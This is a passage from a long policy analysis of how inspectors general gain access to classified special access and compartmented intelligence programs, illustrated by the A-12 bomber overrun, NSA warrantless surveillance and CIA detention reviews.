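An auditor might also seek access too late, after the department has closed the SAP. The department can archive the secrets that still need protection, which keeps the old security controls in place but ends inherited access. Only the relevant SAPCOs keep access, and they may admit others "as necessary to inform current activities". An audit in progress could count as a current activity, though the phrase seems better suited to engineers who want to reuse old work. An IG who expects to examine a program after it ends would be wise to get someone admitted before it closes.

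Each year the Deputy Secretary approves a list of positions whose holders have access to all defense SAPs. The Department of Defense instruction does not name those positions. If the IG or a senior deputy holds one, the OIG always has someone who can nominate its auditors, which could avoid most of these difficulties.

### Where the rules pull apart

Suppose the approval authority rejects the drone auditor because she lacks a need to know. The program's lawyers could argue that nobody has denied the OIG a record, because Instruction 7050.03 entitles only eligible staff to records and she is not eligible.

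The OIG could reply that keeping every auditor out of the program has the same effect as withholding the invoices. The approval authority is a department official, and the instruction forbids officials to deny access. The IG's charter, a directive from the Department of Defense (2012), also allows only the Secretary to deny the IG access, and only in writing. But the charter requires OIG staff to have the appropriate "access authorization", so it leaves the same conflict between the IG's right of access and the need for approval.

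If officials exclude an auditor by citing need to know, the OIG has the better legal argument unless the President personally ordered the exclusion. Under the 2016 Act, only a statute can limit the OIG's access, but need to know comes from presidential orders and department policy. Officials can still insist on vetting, and could reject an auditor over an undisclosed foreign contact, for example, as long as they accepted a qualified colleague instead.

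That is an interpretation, since neither set of rules states it explicitly. An earlier department policy came closer to doing so. Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs (SAPs)* (2013), officials had to treat employees with audit, investigative or statutory oversight duties for SAPs as having a need to know, provided they met the personnel requirements. An approval authority still had to find their access necessary, so entry was not guaranteed. But the policy largely removed the easiest ground for refusing an auditor, which was the lack of a need to know.

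In 2013, auditors could cite a clause in that instruction that presumed their need to know. The 2024 version has no such clause, so auditors now have to demonstrate that need. Its drafters may have thought that the reference to "oversight" in the admission criteria was enough.

A component head who openly objects to releasing records must do so within 15 workdays, but the nomination procedure has no deadline for a decision. A program could therefore delay an audit for months by not answering the form. The procedure does not require anyone to refer a stalled or rejected nomination to the Secretary or Congress. The IG could choose to treat a long delay as a restriction on access and include it in the office's twice-yearly report to Congress.

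### Evidence of practice

OIG inspectors get into SAPs. In 2019 they completed a classified evaluation of security at SAP contractors, according to The Black Vault's *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program*. The DoD Office of Inspector General's undated web page *Intelligence and Special Program Assessments* describes a division, under a deputy IG, whose work included SAPs.

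An individual employee's access may be narrow. Dan Meyer, a lawyer who once worked in the OIG, said in the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force ends in-person hearings for ‘Special Access Program’ appeals* that he had qualified for a small subset of SAPs. One former employee's experience is weak evidence, though, and his job may not have required more access.

This rules out the bleakest reading of the texts, that program managers simply keep inspectors out. It does not show how long OIG staff wait for access, how often officials reject them, or whether the office drops audits when access would be hard to get. The OIG could answer much of this by publishing the number of program access requests it makes each year and the median time to a decision. These figures would probably reveal little about any particular program.

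### The dedicated cadre

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program (SAP) Policy* (2010) once required the IG to maintain "a sufficient dedicated cadre of SAP-trained personnel" for inspections, investigations, evaluations and audits. Staff counted as SAP-trained after completing an orientation course. The directive did not define "sufficient" or require that anyone in the cadre belong to a program.

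A cadre is still useful because, under the nomination rule, an OIG auditor who is already in a program can nominate the next one. If an office's last auditor in a program retires without a replacement, the office has to ask outsiders for help.

The 2024 reissue of the directive drops the IG's cadre clause. This seems to be part of a general trimming rather than an attack on the office, because the 2010 version imposed similar duties on the department's general counsel, its testing director and several defense agencies, and nearly all of those are gone too. The 2024 instruction does require a dedicated cadre for SAP security and audit work, but it assigns that duty to the officials who manage or oversee the programs, so the auditors answer to the people whose programs they check.

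The IG's duty remains in the charter directive, which repeats the cadre requirement. The charter cites the 2010 policy as the source, so someone could argue that the duty lapsed when the department replaced that policy. That argument seems weak, because the charter states the requirement in its own words and the IG still cited the charter as authority in Instruction 7050.03, two months after the new SAP policy came out. The department could easily remove the doubt by correcting the reference.

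The January 2025 security manual appears to be the latest major change to the admission rules. It replaced three older volumes and restored neither the cadre clause nor the 2013 presumption about need to know.

The IG also has no seat on the Special Access Program Oversight Committee, the senior body that reviews defense SAPs. The Deputy Secretary chairs it, and its members include under secretaries, senior military officers and the general counsel. The 2010 committee had no IG either. Full membership might be a mistake, because an IG who had helped to recommend a program would have a conflict of interest when auditing it. A right to attend as an observer, or to receive the committee's papers, would give the IG the information without that conflict.

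### Programs nobody has mentioned

None of these rules helps if the drone is in an unacknowledged SAP and the auditor has never heard of it.

An IG can learn of a SAP from an employee's tip, but the reporting rules complicate this. The Department of Defense forbids people to report fraud or waste in a SAP through the channels for ordinary classified work and requires them to use one provided by the security director of the component's SAPCO. The likely reason, which is sound, is that the people who answer an ordinary hotline may not have access to the program. Employees do not need management's permission to make a report. But the component that manages the program chooses the special channel, and the rule does not require that channel to lead to the OIG. An employee who follows the rules could therefore report a serious fraud without the IG ever learning of the program.

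The Department of Defense's central records are more promising. The department requires a single authoritative repository of everyone with access to a defense SAP and every accredited SAP facility. The Joint Access Database Environment (JADE) holds the personnel records. Officials created this system to manage access, but the OIG could use it to find gaps in its own coverage.

If, hypothetically, the repository lists 80 programs and OIG staff have access to 50, the office could not immediately begin auditing the other 30. Some of those may be small or nearly finished, but if one spends a billion dollars a year, the IG would have a strong reason to get a staff member access before any complaint arrives.

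The IG can request such a list without knowing any program's name. The repository is a record available to the department and relevant to the OIG's work, so the right of access should cover it. The request would need care because the department's classification guidance protects the nicknames of SAPs and even the number of them. A few OIG staff with broad access could handle the list and tell their colleagues only what an audit required. The current rules neither give these staff standing access to the repository nor expressly rule it out.

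JADE's value depends on what people enter, and some contractors cannot access it and keep their own files. Record-keeping has also failed inside the government. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2017) found that the Defense Contract Audit Agency's unit for classified work had not maintained a list of which SAPs its own auditors could enter. That lapse was in the unit's own records, not in the central database.

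The OIG could test the repository against other records that different people keep for different purposes:

- **Budgets.** The department's comptroller leads the budget reviews for all activities that defense SAPs protect. Money without a matching entry in the repository would be worth investigating.
- **Buildings.** The department-wide SAPCO gives the oversight committee an annual report on approved SAP facilities, sorted by military installation and contractor location.
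- **New projects.** When a component proposes SAP protection for something new, the department-wide SAPCO normally assigns it a project number. The component then has 45 days to submit a plan for placing it in the hierarchy, and the project ends automatically after 210 days without a decision or a waiver.
- **Annual reviews.** The oversight committee considers each year whether every defense SAP still needs special protection, and whether each waived program should stay waived.

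These checks would work best for finding programs missed through neglect, such as one the OIG had overlooked for a decade. They would work less well if officials deliberately kept a project out of the SAP system, because it might have no number, no entry and a misleading budget line. An inspector would probably need a witness to find it. The repository also covers only defense SAPs, so even a complete list would omit the intelligence agencies' compartments.

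## What inspections of special access programs have found

Inspectors have inspected SAPs for decades, but the fullest public findings concern one Navy bomber that the government cancelled in 1991. The Defense Department's OIG has published little more than the titles of much of the later work.

### The A-12 bomber

The Navy wanted the A-12 Avenger II as a stealth bomber for its aircraft carriers, and ran it as a SAP from the start. In January 1988 it hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the aircraft. The contract had a ceiling price of about $4.8 billion, and the companies had to pay any costs above it. The first flight was due in June 1990, according to DoD OIG's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

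The Pentagon had an office that specialized in spotting overruns on large contracts. Abba (2026), a former analyst there, wrote in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that the office could not carry out its routine oversight of the A-12 because the program was so highly classified. The Navy sent the contractors' cost reports to the Office of the Secretary of Defense every quarter. The analysts worked in that organization, but special access controls kept them from reading the reports.

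The analysts gained access only because the Secretary of Defense ordered a review of four major aircraft programs. On March 26, 1990, officials read one analyst into the program, and he soon told his supervisor, Gary Christle, that the contract was a disaster. Christle compared the figures with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage of development. Within a day or two, he estimated that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion, while the Navy and both companies still projected that costs would stay below it.

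This looks like a simple case of secrecy hiding an overrun, but people with access had seen trouble much earlier.

| Date | Who made the projection | Projected cost | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | About $200 million over the ceiling | The program manager kept reporting that costs would stay under it |
| October 1989 | Staff of the Pentagon's comptroller | $500 million over, with a one-year delay | Officials withdrew the draft after the Navy Secretary and the acquisition chief disagreed with it |
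| March 1990 | Christle's office | At least $1 billion over | The acquisition chief did not press the warning with the Secretary of Defense |
| June 1990 | The contractors | Over by more than they could absorb | The Navy opened an inquiry |
| December 1990 | The Navy's program office | $7.5 billion in total, or about $2.7 billion over | The Secretary cancelled the program in January |

The acquisition chief, John Betti, heard Christle's estimate on April 4. Three weeks later the Secretary announced that the A-12 would continue. On May 31 the Navy ordered six aircraft for about $1.2 billion, and the next day the contractors admitted they could not meet the ceiling.

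Special access restrictions therefore explain part of the failure. They kept out the department's most experienced independent analysts for more than two years after the contract award, but they do not explain why managers disregarded the figures they had. The Navy's inquiry, which the OIG endorsed, concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problem if people had used them properly. The Defense Contract Audit Agency had auditors at both companies' plants, but they skipped essential checks. The agency later calculated that the government had overpaid the contractors by about $227 million.

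Late access also made the warning easier to dismiss. Betti told the OIG that he considered Christle very knowledgeable but a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new to the data only because the department had kept him from it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* seems right to list excessive secrecy as one cause among several; others included overoptimistic contractors and officials who were reluctant to challenge their superiors.

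The OIG also found that security rules had given a contractor control over its overseers' notes. In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth. Before leaving, they had to hand over their notes so the company could check them for classified information and send them on. The company lost one set and later concluded that it had contained nothing classified. The procedure appeared to comply with the rules, but the IG, Susan Crawford, questioned any arrangement that let a contractor hold its overseers' work. She recommended that the Secretary address oversight of SAPs in general.

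The OIG's own inquiry began in June 1990, after the contractors' admission. In a fuller review starting in October, its staff examined records at both plants and the program office, and they reported good cooperation. They relied on the Navy's checks of the contractors' cost systems instead of testing the data themselves, and they left it to criminal investigators to determine when the companies knew about the overrun. On January 4, 1991, they advised the department to terminate the contract for default, and the Navy did so three days later. The published review is frank about money and schedules but gives few technical details. For example, the OIG wrote that the aircraft would exceed its weight limit but gave neither the limit nor the expected weight.

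The department had spent about $3 billion on the program by then, according to GAO (1991), Congress's audit agency. GAO also wanted to examine a decision to let the contractors postpone repaying $1.35 billion. In April 1991, after the aircraft had been canceled, GAO testified that the department had not yet given it the access it needed. The dispute over the termination ended years later, when Boeing agreed to give the Navy three electronic warfare jets and General Dynamics agreed to a $200 million credit on a destroyer, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

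### Audits in the early 1990s

Auditors also examined secret programs other than the A-12 in this period. In 1989, GAO noted a trend toward more oversight of SAPs. According to a summary of its later report, *Oversight of Special Access Programs Has Increased*, the department's IG and the military services' audit agencies were doing more of this oversight.

*DOD Inspector General finds classified programs are poorly run*, a news story reposted online in 1993, describes some of the few results that are public. Over two years, the OIG had audited some 15 to 18 highly classified programs and found that managers often ignored acquisition rules and persisted with projects that were obsolete or that military users did not need. The full reports were classified, some at the special access level, but the OIG had included short synopses in a list of its audits.

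A reposted story is a weak source, and the synopses may have left out programs that were running well. Still, the findings are consistent with Brian's argument that secret programs are prone to waste. They also show that the OIG could once release some information about its SAP audits without naming the programs, though it did not always do so. One June 1993 entry in DoD OIG's online list of reports is titled only "CLASSIFIED REPORT".

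### Security at SAP contractors

The OIG's 2019 evaluation of SAP contractors (DODIG-2019-054) examined whether the department's own security inspections of those contractors worked. The Defense Security Service normally inspected companies that handled classified work, but the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could exempt a SAP from these inspections. Under this arrangement, called a carve-out, the responsible part of the department had to inspect the program's contractors itself.

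According to the partly released report, which The Black Vault obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, inspectors visited the department-wide SAP central office, the Air Force Office of Special Investigations and a sample of contractors from October 2017 through December 2018. They used the department's inspection checklist, which covers the handling of Top Secret material, staff vetting, cybersecurity and physical security. They also reviewed alarm records, personnel files and the briefings that companies gave to people joining particular programs. Officials had therefore probably read in at least some of the inspectors.

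The findings remain secret. The OIG released only nine pages, withholding the names of the contractor sites, the number of contractors and its conclusions about whether the inspections were effective. It said disclosure could seriously damage national security. The OIG also noted that nobody had reviewed the subject in the previous five years, a long gap given that the department was checking its own programs.

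This inspection is good evidence that inspectors can enter SAP facilities and see sensitive files, but weaker evidence about what happens when a program has something to hide. Program managers and the OIG both want to keep spies out, and the report even included an appendix answering questions from the director of the SAP central office. An audit of whether a program is worth its cost would probably meet more resistance. The inspectors also reported using no computer-processed data, so they apparently did not search the department's access database for programs or contractors that others had missed.

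### The responsible unit and its recent work

In 2013, the DoD OIG's division for intelligence and special programs listed "critical work on several Special Access Projects" among its recent projects, and its mission still included SAPs in 2016. By 2019 the Evaluations component, which reviews programs and policies across the department, was responsible for the contractor report. The mission statement on DoD OIG's *Evaluations* page refers only to department programs and operations in general. Within that component, a group for space, intelligence, engineering and oversight appears to handle much of the sensitive work. Auditors elsewhere in the OIG can also examine SAPs.

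The OIG's latest detailed list of reports includes some likely candidates. DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 93 reports and advisories from April through September 2025. Three have titles that reveal almost nothing:

- *Evaluation of a Classified Program FY 24-2* (DODIG-2025-128)
- *Management Advisory: Evaluation of a Classified Program FY 24-1* (DODIG-2025-129)
- *Evaluation of a Classified Program FY 25-1* (DODIG-2025-173)

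These may or may not be SAPs, since a program can be classified without special access controls. The numbering suggests a continuing series. A footnote to the second title indicates that the report contained at least one recommendation that managers had not decided on by the end of September. Inspectors therefore found something they thought needed fixing, but outsiders cannot tell how serious it was.

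The three items are about 3 percent of the OIG's output for the period. This share does not measure how much attention SAPs receive, because other reports may cover SAPs under ordinary titles and one classified evaluation may take more work than several routine audits. DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2019) counted 66 audits and evaluations for the six months ending in March 2019, and the contractor report was probably one of them.

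The Department of Defense OIG now calls itself the Department of War OIG. It issued 71 reports and advisories in the six months ending in March 2026, according to its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026). Its IG, Platte Moring, also became the lead IG for a classified operation. That role will require access to closely held information, but the operation is not necessarily a SAP.

### Unidentified objects and hidden programs

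The most public claims about concealed SAPs concern unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's term for objects in the air, sea or space that observers cannot immediately identify. At a House hearing in November 2024, the journalist Michael Shellenberger presented a report he attributed to a current or former government official. According to Medill on the Hill (2024), the official alleged that the executive branch had handled the issue without Congress's knowledge, possibly for decades, and described an unacknowledged SAP called Immaculate Constellation that held classified images of such objects. David Grusch, a former intelligence officer, had earlier claimed that the government possessed nonhuman craft, but The Hill noted that he had offered no evidence.

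The SAP statute directs the department to notify the defense committees about SAPs, and a waiver narrows that audience further. The fact that a member of Congress has never heard of a program is therefore not good evidence that the department broke the law. In written testimony, Shellenberger (2024) incorrectly argued that the law requires the department to notify the "Gang of Eight", which includes the leaders of the intelligence committees.

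The OIG's study of these objects, which ran from May 2021 through June 2023, instead examined how well the department detected, reported and analyzed sightings. Its staff interviewed senior officials and requested data from the military services and the four defense intelligence agencies. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Actions Regarding Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (2024), the public summary of report DODIG-2023-109, describes an uncoordinated effort in which the department had no overall policy, the services had developed their own procedures, and planners had largely left out the regional military commands. The OIG made five recommendations, mostly for written guidance.

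The summary does not address whether anyone was hiding a program, and the OIG kept some of its other findings classified. The Black Vault's *Department of War Cites National Security to Hide Core UAP Evaluation Details* (2026) reported on the June 2026 release of the original project proposal. Censors had removed several steps of the OIG's method and the specific questions it planned to answer, and about 245 pages still awaited review. The missing passages could concern SAPs, but they could equally describe radar systems or gaps in air defense.

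The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which the department set up in 2022 to investigate sightings, conducted the official review that did address hidden programs. For its *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024), AARO interviewed about 30 people and searched classified and unclassified archives. It also worked with the officials who oversee defense SAPs and the intelligence agencies' controlled access programs, according to a Pentagon statement posted on The Black Vault. AARO concluded that some alleged programs did not exist and that other claims were based on misunderstandings of real national security programs, Universe Today reported. In a passage Shellenberger quoted, AARO attributed the story of a cover-up largely to "circular reporting" among people who already believed it.

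The Debrief (2024) objected that Congress had required a history of the phenomena, but AARO had delivered a summary of past government investigations. Other critics complained of factual errors and poor references. A more important weakness for oversight is that AARO belongs to the department and lacks an IG's statutory independence. It also relied on the SAP system's own managers, who might not know about a project deliberately kept out of that system. Its report covered events only up to October 2023, a year before the hearing on Immaculate Constellation, so it does not settle that claim.

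Even so, AARO's account is much more plausible than the allegations. SAPs are compartmented, so people who glimpse one part of a secret aircraft program could easily misunderstand it. The claims about alien technology rest on testimony without public physical evidence. Neither review tested the separate and more reasonable worry that officials could hide an ordinary SAP from Congress or the IG.

### Gaps in the public record

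These cases are not a representative sample. The A-12 case became public because the program collapsed and members of Congress demanded answers, and the contractor report became public because a private researcher requested it. More importantly, the sample excludes any program that kept inspectors out, because no inspection report would exist.

Suppose the OIG seeks access to ten SAPs. Officials grant access to seven within a month and to two more after a year, and the OIG drops the last review because the delay has made it pointless. The public might eventually see nine vague report titles and no reported denial, just as it would if the OIG had asked for only nine programs and received access to all of them immediately.

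The IG's twice-yearly report to Congress would mention the delays only if the IG chose to call them restrictions, and the details might be classified. The absence of public complaints is therefore only weak evidence that the IG has complete access.

Members of Congress with the right access can read the classified reports and judge whether the inspectors asked hard questions, but everyone else has to take the reports' quality on trust. The OIG could help the public rely less on trust by publishing how many of its classified evaluations concerned SAPs, how many recommendations they contained, and how many of those recommendations were accepted by managers. It already publishes similar totals for its work as a whole.

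## Access to compartmented intelligence programs

The public record is fuller for intelligence programs than for defense SAPs because details later emerged about two of the most closely held programs begun after September 11, 2001: the National Security Agency's surveillance without court orders and the CIA's detention and interrogation of suspected terrorists. Officials kept inspectors general out of these programs by leaving them off the access list or not telling them that the program existed, although no statute barred them from either.

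### The access clauses

Under 50 U.S.C. § 3517, the CIA's IG has direct access to all records that relate to the programs the office oversees. The IG may also question any employee of the agency or its contractors whose testimony is needed. The Director can fire an employee or end a contract over a failure to cooperate, a penalty that the IG Act's access clause does not include.

In 2010, Congress gave the intelligence community IG similar rights, covering employees of every intelligence agency. It also provided that the classification or compartmentation of material is not "in and of itself" a sufficient reason to deny access (50 U.S.C. § 3033), a provision it had not included in the 1989 CIA clause. Under this wording, an official could still offer a further reason, such as danger to a particular source, but could not deny access solely because a file is compartmented.

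The IGs of the four defense intelligence agencies rely on the IG Act, including the stronger right of access that Congress enacted in 2016. They came under the Act only in 2010. Before then, the NSA's IG served under the agency's internal rules and had no statutory right to its records. Intelligence chiefs have the power to stop an inquiry despite any of these rights.

### Who controls entry

Controlled access programs have up to three levels: a control system, its compartments, and their sub-compartments. Intelligence Community Directive 906, *Controlled Access Programs*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), governs these programs. Under the current version, only the Director or the principal deputy may create, change or end a program at any level. The previous version let the Director delegate some of that power to agency managers, according to the Congressional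 Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022).

Cleared people with a justified need to know are generally eligible for access. But the Director or principal deputy can restrict a program further, to a fixed number of places, called billets, or to people listed by name or position. They must review these limits at least once a year. If all of a program's billets are full, an inspector with an excellent reason for access might have to wait until someone leaves or the Director approves another billet.

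The directive does not mention inspectors general, reserve billets for them, or presume that they have a need to know. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service notes that the President's order on classification allows access by the head of the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that monitors secrecy rules. Usually one other member of that office's staff can also be admitted.

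The directive is more helpful to an IG who wants to find out which programs exist. ODNI keeps a registry of every control system, compartment and sub-compartment, and agencies must record each person's access in a database called Scattered Castles. The intelligence community IG works inside ODNI and should be able to get the registry under the statute. Only the Director or principal deputy can exempt a program from these requirements, so a list of exemptions would also be worth requesting. Since 2022, agencies have also had to notify Congress before creating a program and give the intelligence and appropriations committees a list of their compartments every year.

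However, the directive has a large gap because it does not apply to special access programs under the National Security Council, such as covert action. The CIA's detention program was a covert action, and the White House decided which overseers could have access to the surveillance program. A registry of ordinary compartments might therefore have omitted both programs.

The Defense Department has promised its senior intelligence oversight official, who is not an IG, broader access. A 2017 directive gave this official "complete and unrestricted access" to information about defense intelligence activities, regardless of compartment, according to FAS's *DoD* (2017), a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The directive also required heads of defense intelligence agencies to give internal overseers access to any employee. Its wording avoids the conflict that defense auditors face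 between their right to records and the rules for admission to programs. But the official lacks an IG's statutory independence, the department can rewrite the directive, and no Pentagon directive can bind the White House.

### Ten months without the NSA's inspector general

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain international calls and emails without a court order and collect telephone and internet records in bulk. He renewed the authorization every month or two for more than five years. The fullest account is the joint report that Congress ordered in 2008 from the Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009). The government released a partly declassified version in 2015 because of a lawsuit by the New York Times, as DOJ OIG announced.

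Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, could clear the people who ran the program at the NSA, the FBI and the CIA, and he later delegated that authority to the program's manager. He needed White House approval to clear members of Congress, the NSA's IG, or judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves intelligence wiretaps. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), about 90 NSA employees were cleared after the first week. By June 2002 more than 500 people in all had been cleared, but the IG still had not.

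The White House let him in that August, ten months after the program began. The people involved gave different explanations for the delay:

- The NSA's general counsel said that the President would not allow it sooner.
- Hayden did not recall a specific reason, but thought it would have been inappropriate to brief the IG before operations had stabilized and while nobody knew how long the program would last.
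- The IG pointed out that he had taken the job only in April 2002, and that officials may have been reluctant to clear a new or acting IG.

Hayden's explanation might justify a delay of a few weeks, but it is a weak justification for ten months, during which the President kept renewing the program and the NSA briefed two judges and several members of Congress. Hayden eventually pressed to have the IG admitted to the program, and recalled having to "make a case" to the White House.

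The NSA's lawyers provided most of the oversight in the meantime. The general counsel had learned of the program on its first day and told Hayden the next day that it was legal, so that office was checking a program it had already approved.

### What the inspectors found once inside

The NSA's IG soon found that some staff had unknowingly violated the President's authorization because they were not allowed to read it. In December 2002 the IG recommended that Hayden give them written instructions. David Addington, the Vice President's counsel, refused to let them see the authorization's terms, but from March 2003 Hayden sent key managers letters explaining what they were permitted to do.

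In February 2003 the IG's office learned that the NSA had not reported some violations to the outside overseers entitled to know about them, because none of those overseers had the clearance to read the report. Meanwhile, the agency's quarterly reports had stated that its director knew of no unlawful surveillance beyond what they described. On the IG's advice, the NSA began reporting violations to the President through his counsel. This was an improvement, but the White House controlled the program, and the usual overseers were still not told about the violations.

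The office then completed three investigations and ten reviews. It found no intentional misuse. One review found that the NSA had continued to monitor some telephone numbers and email addresses after it should have stopped, and had monitored others because of typing errors. One investigation led to the program manager's replacement. A May 2004 report did not reach the Senate intelligence committee until May 2006, or its House counterpart until January 2008.

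Giving an IG access to the program did not settle whether the program was legal. The NSA's IG and lawyers both read the authorization as allowing the agency to collect internet records in bulk. In March 2004, lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal surveillance law prohibited this collection as the NSA was doing it, and the President withdrew his approval.

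OLC might have reached that conclusion earlier if more of its lawyers had known about the program. John Yoo was the only OLC lawyer who advised on it until he left in May 2003. His successors found that his memorandums did not accurately describe what the NSA was collecting, and they had to press the White House to give more of their colleagues access. The Justice Department's IG later called the reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate".

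The bulk internet collection therefore ran for about two and a half years on faulty legal advice. In July 2004 the surveillance court approved a similar collection with added restrictions, which suggests that a lawful route might have been available much sooner.

The tight limits on access also affected criminal cases and intelligence work. No Justice Department lawyer responsible for terrorism prosecutions had access to the program until mid-2004. Prosecutors must disclose certain evidence to defendants, and the department's IG recommended that it consider re-examining past cases for material it should have handed over. Many CIA officers said the agency could not make full use of the program because too few working-level staff had access to it.

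### The Justice Department's two watchdogs

The Justice Department's IG, Glenn Fine, had obtained clearances for himself and two supervisors by October 2006. That month he asked for more clearances so that his staff could conduct a full review. The Attorney General forwarded the request to the White House, which agreed about a month later, according to a letter from Fine quoted in Scoop's *DOJ Probes NSA Spying, Democrats Suspicious* (2006).

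That was five years after the program began and eleven months after the New York Times had revealed it. The review covered the department's use of program information and its compliance with the rules. The Los Angeles Times' *NSA spy program is under review* reported that Fine was not expected to examine whether the program was constitutional. His office got a broader mandate only when Congress ordered the joint review in 2008, after the surveillance had come under court supervision.

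The department's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) fared worse. In January 2006, Representative Maurice Hinchey and three colleagues asked it to investigate the role of the department's lawyers in the program, according to a report by the U.S. House of Representatives (2006). OPR requested clearances that month and several times afterward. On May 9 it learned that its requests had been denied, and it closed the inquiry without making "any meaningful progress", its head wrote in a letter quoted in Government Executive's *Investigators denied clearances for probe of eavesdropping program* (2006).

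In July, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Bush himself had refused the clearances, according to Media Matters' *AP article on new DOJ probe of domestic spying program* (2006). Gonzales had a stake in the matter because, as White House counsel in March 2004, he had signed the program's legal certification after the Justice Department refused to.

Preventing leaks seems an unlikely reason for the refusal. The government had cleared just over 3,000 people for the program by January 2007, including 64 at the Justice Department, and a small team of ethics investigators would have added little risk. OPR received its clearances in November 2007, shortly after Michael Mukasey replaced Gonzales. Congress had wanted OPR's findings included in the joint report, but they were not ready when the IGs finished in July 2009.

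### The CIA's detention program

The CIA's inspector general had a statutory right to records throughout this period, and nobody needed White House permission to brief him, but his office still learned of the detention program late.

The CIA captured its first important detainee, Abu Zubaydah, in March 2002 and began waterboarding him in August. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004), the head of the agency's clandestine service told the office about the program that November and said he had sent a team to look into a detainee's death. In January 2003 he reported that officers had used unauthorized techniques on another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, and asked the office to investigate. Other employees had separately raised concerns about human rights. The IG, John Helgerson, opened a broad review that month.

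Once Helgerson's staff knew what to ask for, they had extensive access. CIA offices gave them more than 38,000 pages of documents, and they conducted over 100 interviews, including one with the Director, George Tenet. They also visited interrogation sites and reviewed 92 videotapes of Abu Zubaydah's detention before the CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005.

The review, finished in May 2004, found that officers had threatened al-Nashiri with a handgun and a power drill without authorization. It also found that interrogators had used waterboarding more often, and with more water, than the Justice Department's legal advice had described. Within weeks, Tenet temporarily suspended the harsh techniques while he sought new legal and policy approval. The review gave officials a more accurate account of the program, but they still decided whether to continue it. In 2005 the Justice Department issued new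 opinions that drew on the review's findings and again approved the techniques, including waterboarding.

The Senate intelligence committee took a harsher view of the CIA's cooperation in its 2014 study of the program. It concluded that the agency had impeded its IG, partly because it had held at least 22 detainees before telling him. It also found that CIA staff had given his office inaccurate information about how the program worked and how effective it was, some of which appeared in the 2004 review. The CIA disputed the charge of obstruction. Both accounts could be partly right, because the office received an unusual amount of material but depended on the program's own staff to interpret much of it.

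### The director investigates the inspector

According to the Senate committee, Porter Goss, who followed Tenet as Director, asked Helgerson in 2005 not to start further reviews of detention until he had finished those under way. In October 2007 the New York Times reported that Hayden, who became Director in 2006, had ordered an inquiry, led by his adviser Robert Deitz, into the IG's office. Deitz had been the NSA's general counsel during the months when its IG was shut out of the surveillance program.

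Some CIA officers complained that Helgerson's investigators were biased against people who had worked on detention and that their inquiries took too long. These concerns were legitimate, since a slow investigation can damage the career of someone who did nothing wrong. But a council of federal IGs already had a committee to examine such complaints. Frederick Hitz, a former CIA inspector general, objected that it is awkward for the Director to investigate the IG, who is supposed to be able to investigate the Director.

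In February 2008 Hayden told employees that Helgerson had agreed that his office would appoint an ombudsman and a quality control officer, record more interviews, and try to finish its work sooner. Most of these changes would be reasonable in any investigative office, and none restricted the office's access to records. But an office that has just been investigated over one set of inquiries may hesitate to start another.

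### What stood in the way

| Office | Length of the delay | Obstacle | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA IG | Ten months from the start of the program | White House control of the list | Violations went unreported to outside overseers |
| Justice Department IG | Five years before staff could begin a full review | White House control of the list | The review opened about two months before the last surveillance moved under court orders |
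| OPR | 22 months from its first request | The President's refusal | Its findings were missing from the 2009 joint report |
| CIA IG | About eight months from the first major capture | Nobody told the office | The CIA held at least 22 people, one of whom died, before the IG could look |

The delay may not have caused all of the consequences. An IG who had known about the detention program in the summer of 2002 might still not have visited the site where the prisoner died that November. But the CIA would have had a reason to write down its rules for handling prisoners sooner, and the lack of clear guidance in the early months was one of the review's main criticisms.

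A stronger access statute would have helped most at the NSA, whose IG had no statutory right to records in 2001 but has one today. The White House's role is harder to address. If a President personally decides who may have access to a program, the IG's statutory right conflicts with the President's claim of constitutional authority over access, which Congress has never settled. The President's order would also not necessarily trigger the procedure for notifying Congress, which begins when the Secretary of Defense formally stops an inquiry by the NSA IG.

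The CIA's IG had a statutory right of access and a fairly cooperative agency, but neither helped until someone told the IG about the program. A requirement to notify the IG when a program starts would have addressed that problem more directly than any new right to the program's files.

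## Refused interviews, missing records and shrinking offices

Since the 2016 Act, agencies have seldom had a good legal argument for withholding records from their own IGs, yet some IGs have obtained little. An IG cannot use a right to records to recover a deleted message or make a Cabinet secretary sit for an interview. The right is also of little use to an IG who lacks the staff to exercise it or fears dismissal for pressing a request.

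### The Veterans Affairs whistleblower office

In 2017 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) opened an office to handle whistleblower complaints and investigate senior managers. The VA's IG, Michael Missal, asked in 2018 for access to that office's records, including its complaint database. The acting Secretary, Peter O'Rourke, had recently run the office. The department resisted, calling the request too broad and raising privacy concerns. O'Rourke reminded Missal in a letter that he was the IG's "immediate supervisor".

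An agency head has general supervision over the IG, but the IG Act does not make that a ground for withholding records. Missal took the dispute to Congress, and the Senate voted to stop the department from spending money to deny him access. The department relented in July. In October 2019 his office reported that the whistleblower office had misread its mandate and had sometimes failed the employees it was supposed to protect.

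Publicity worked here because Missal could describe the disputed database openly and senators could debate it. An IG denied access to a waived SAP could appeal only to the few members of Congress who knew about the program.

### The Secret Service's missing messages

On February 26, 2021, the OIG at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked the Secret Service for electronic communications about the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The Secret Service had begun resetting employees' phones in January, as part of a planned change to its phone management system, and some phones lost data. When the OIG later asked for the text messages of 24 employees, the Secret Service produced a single exchange.

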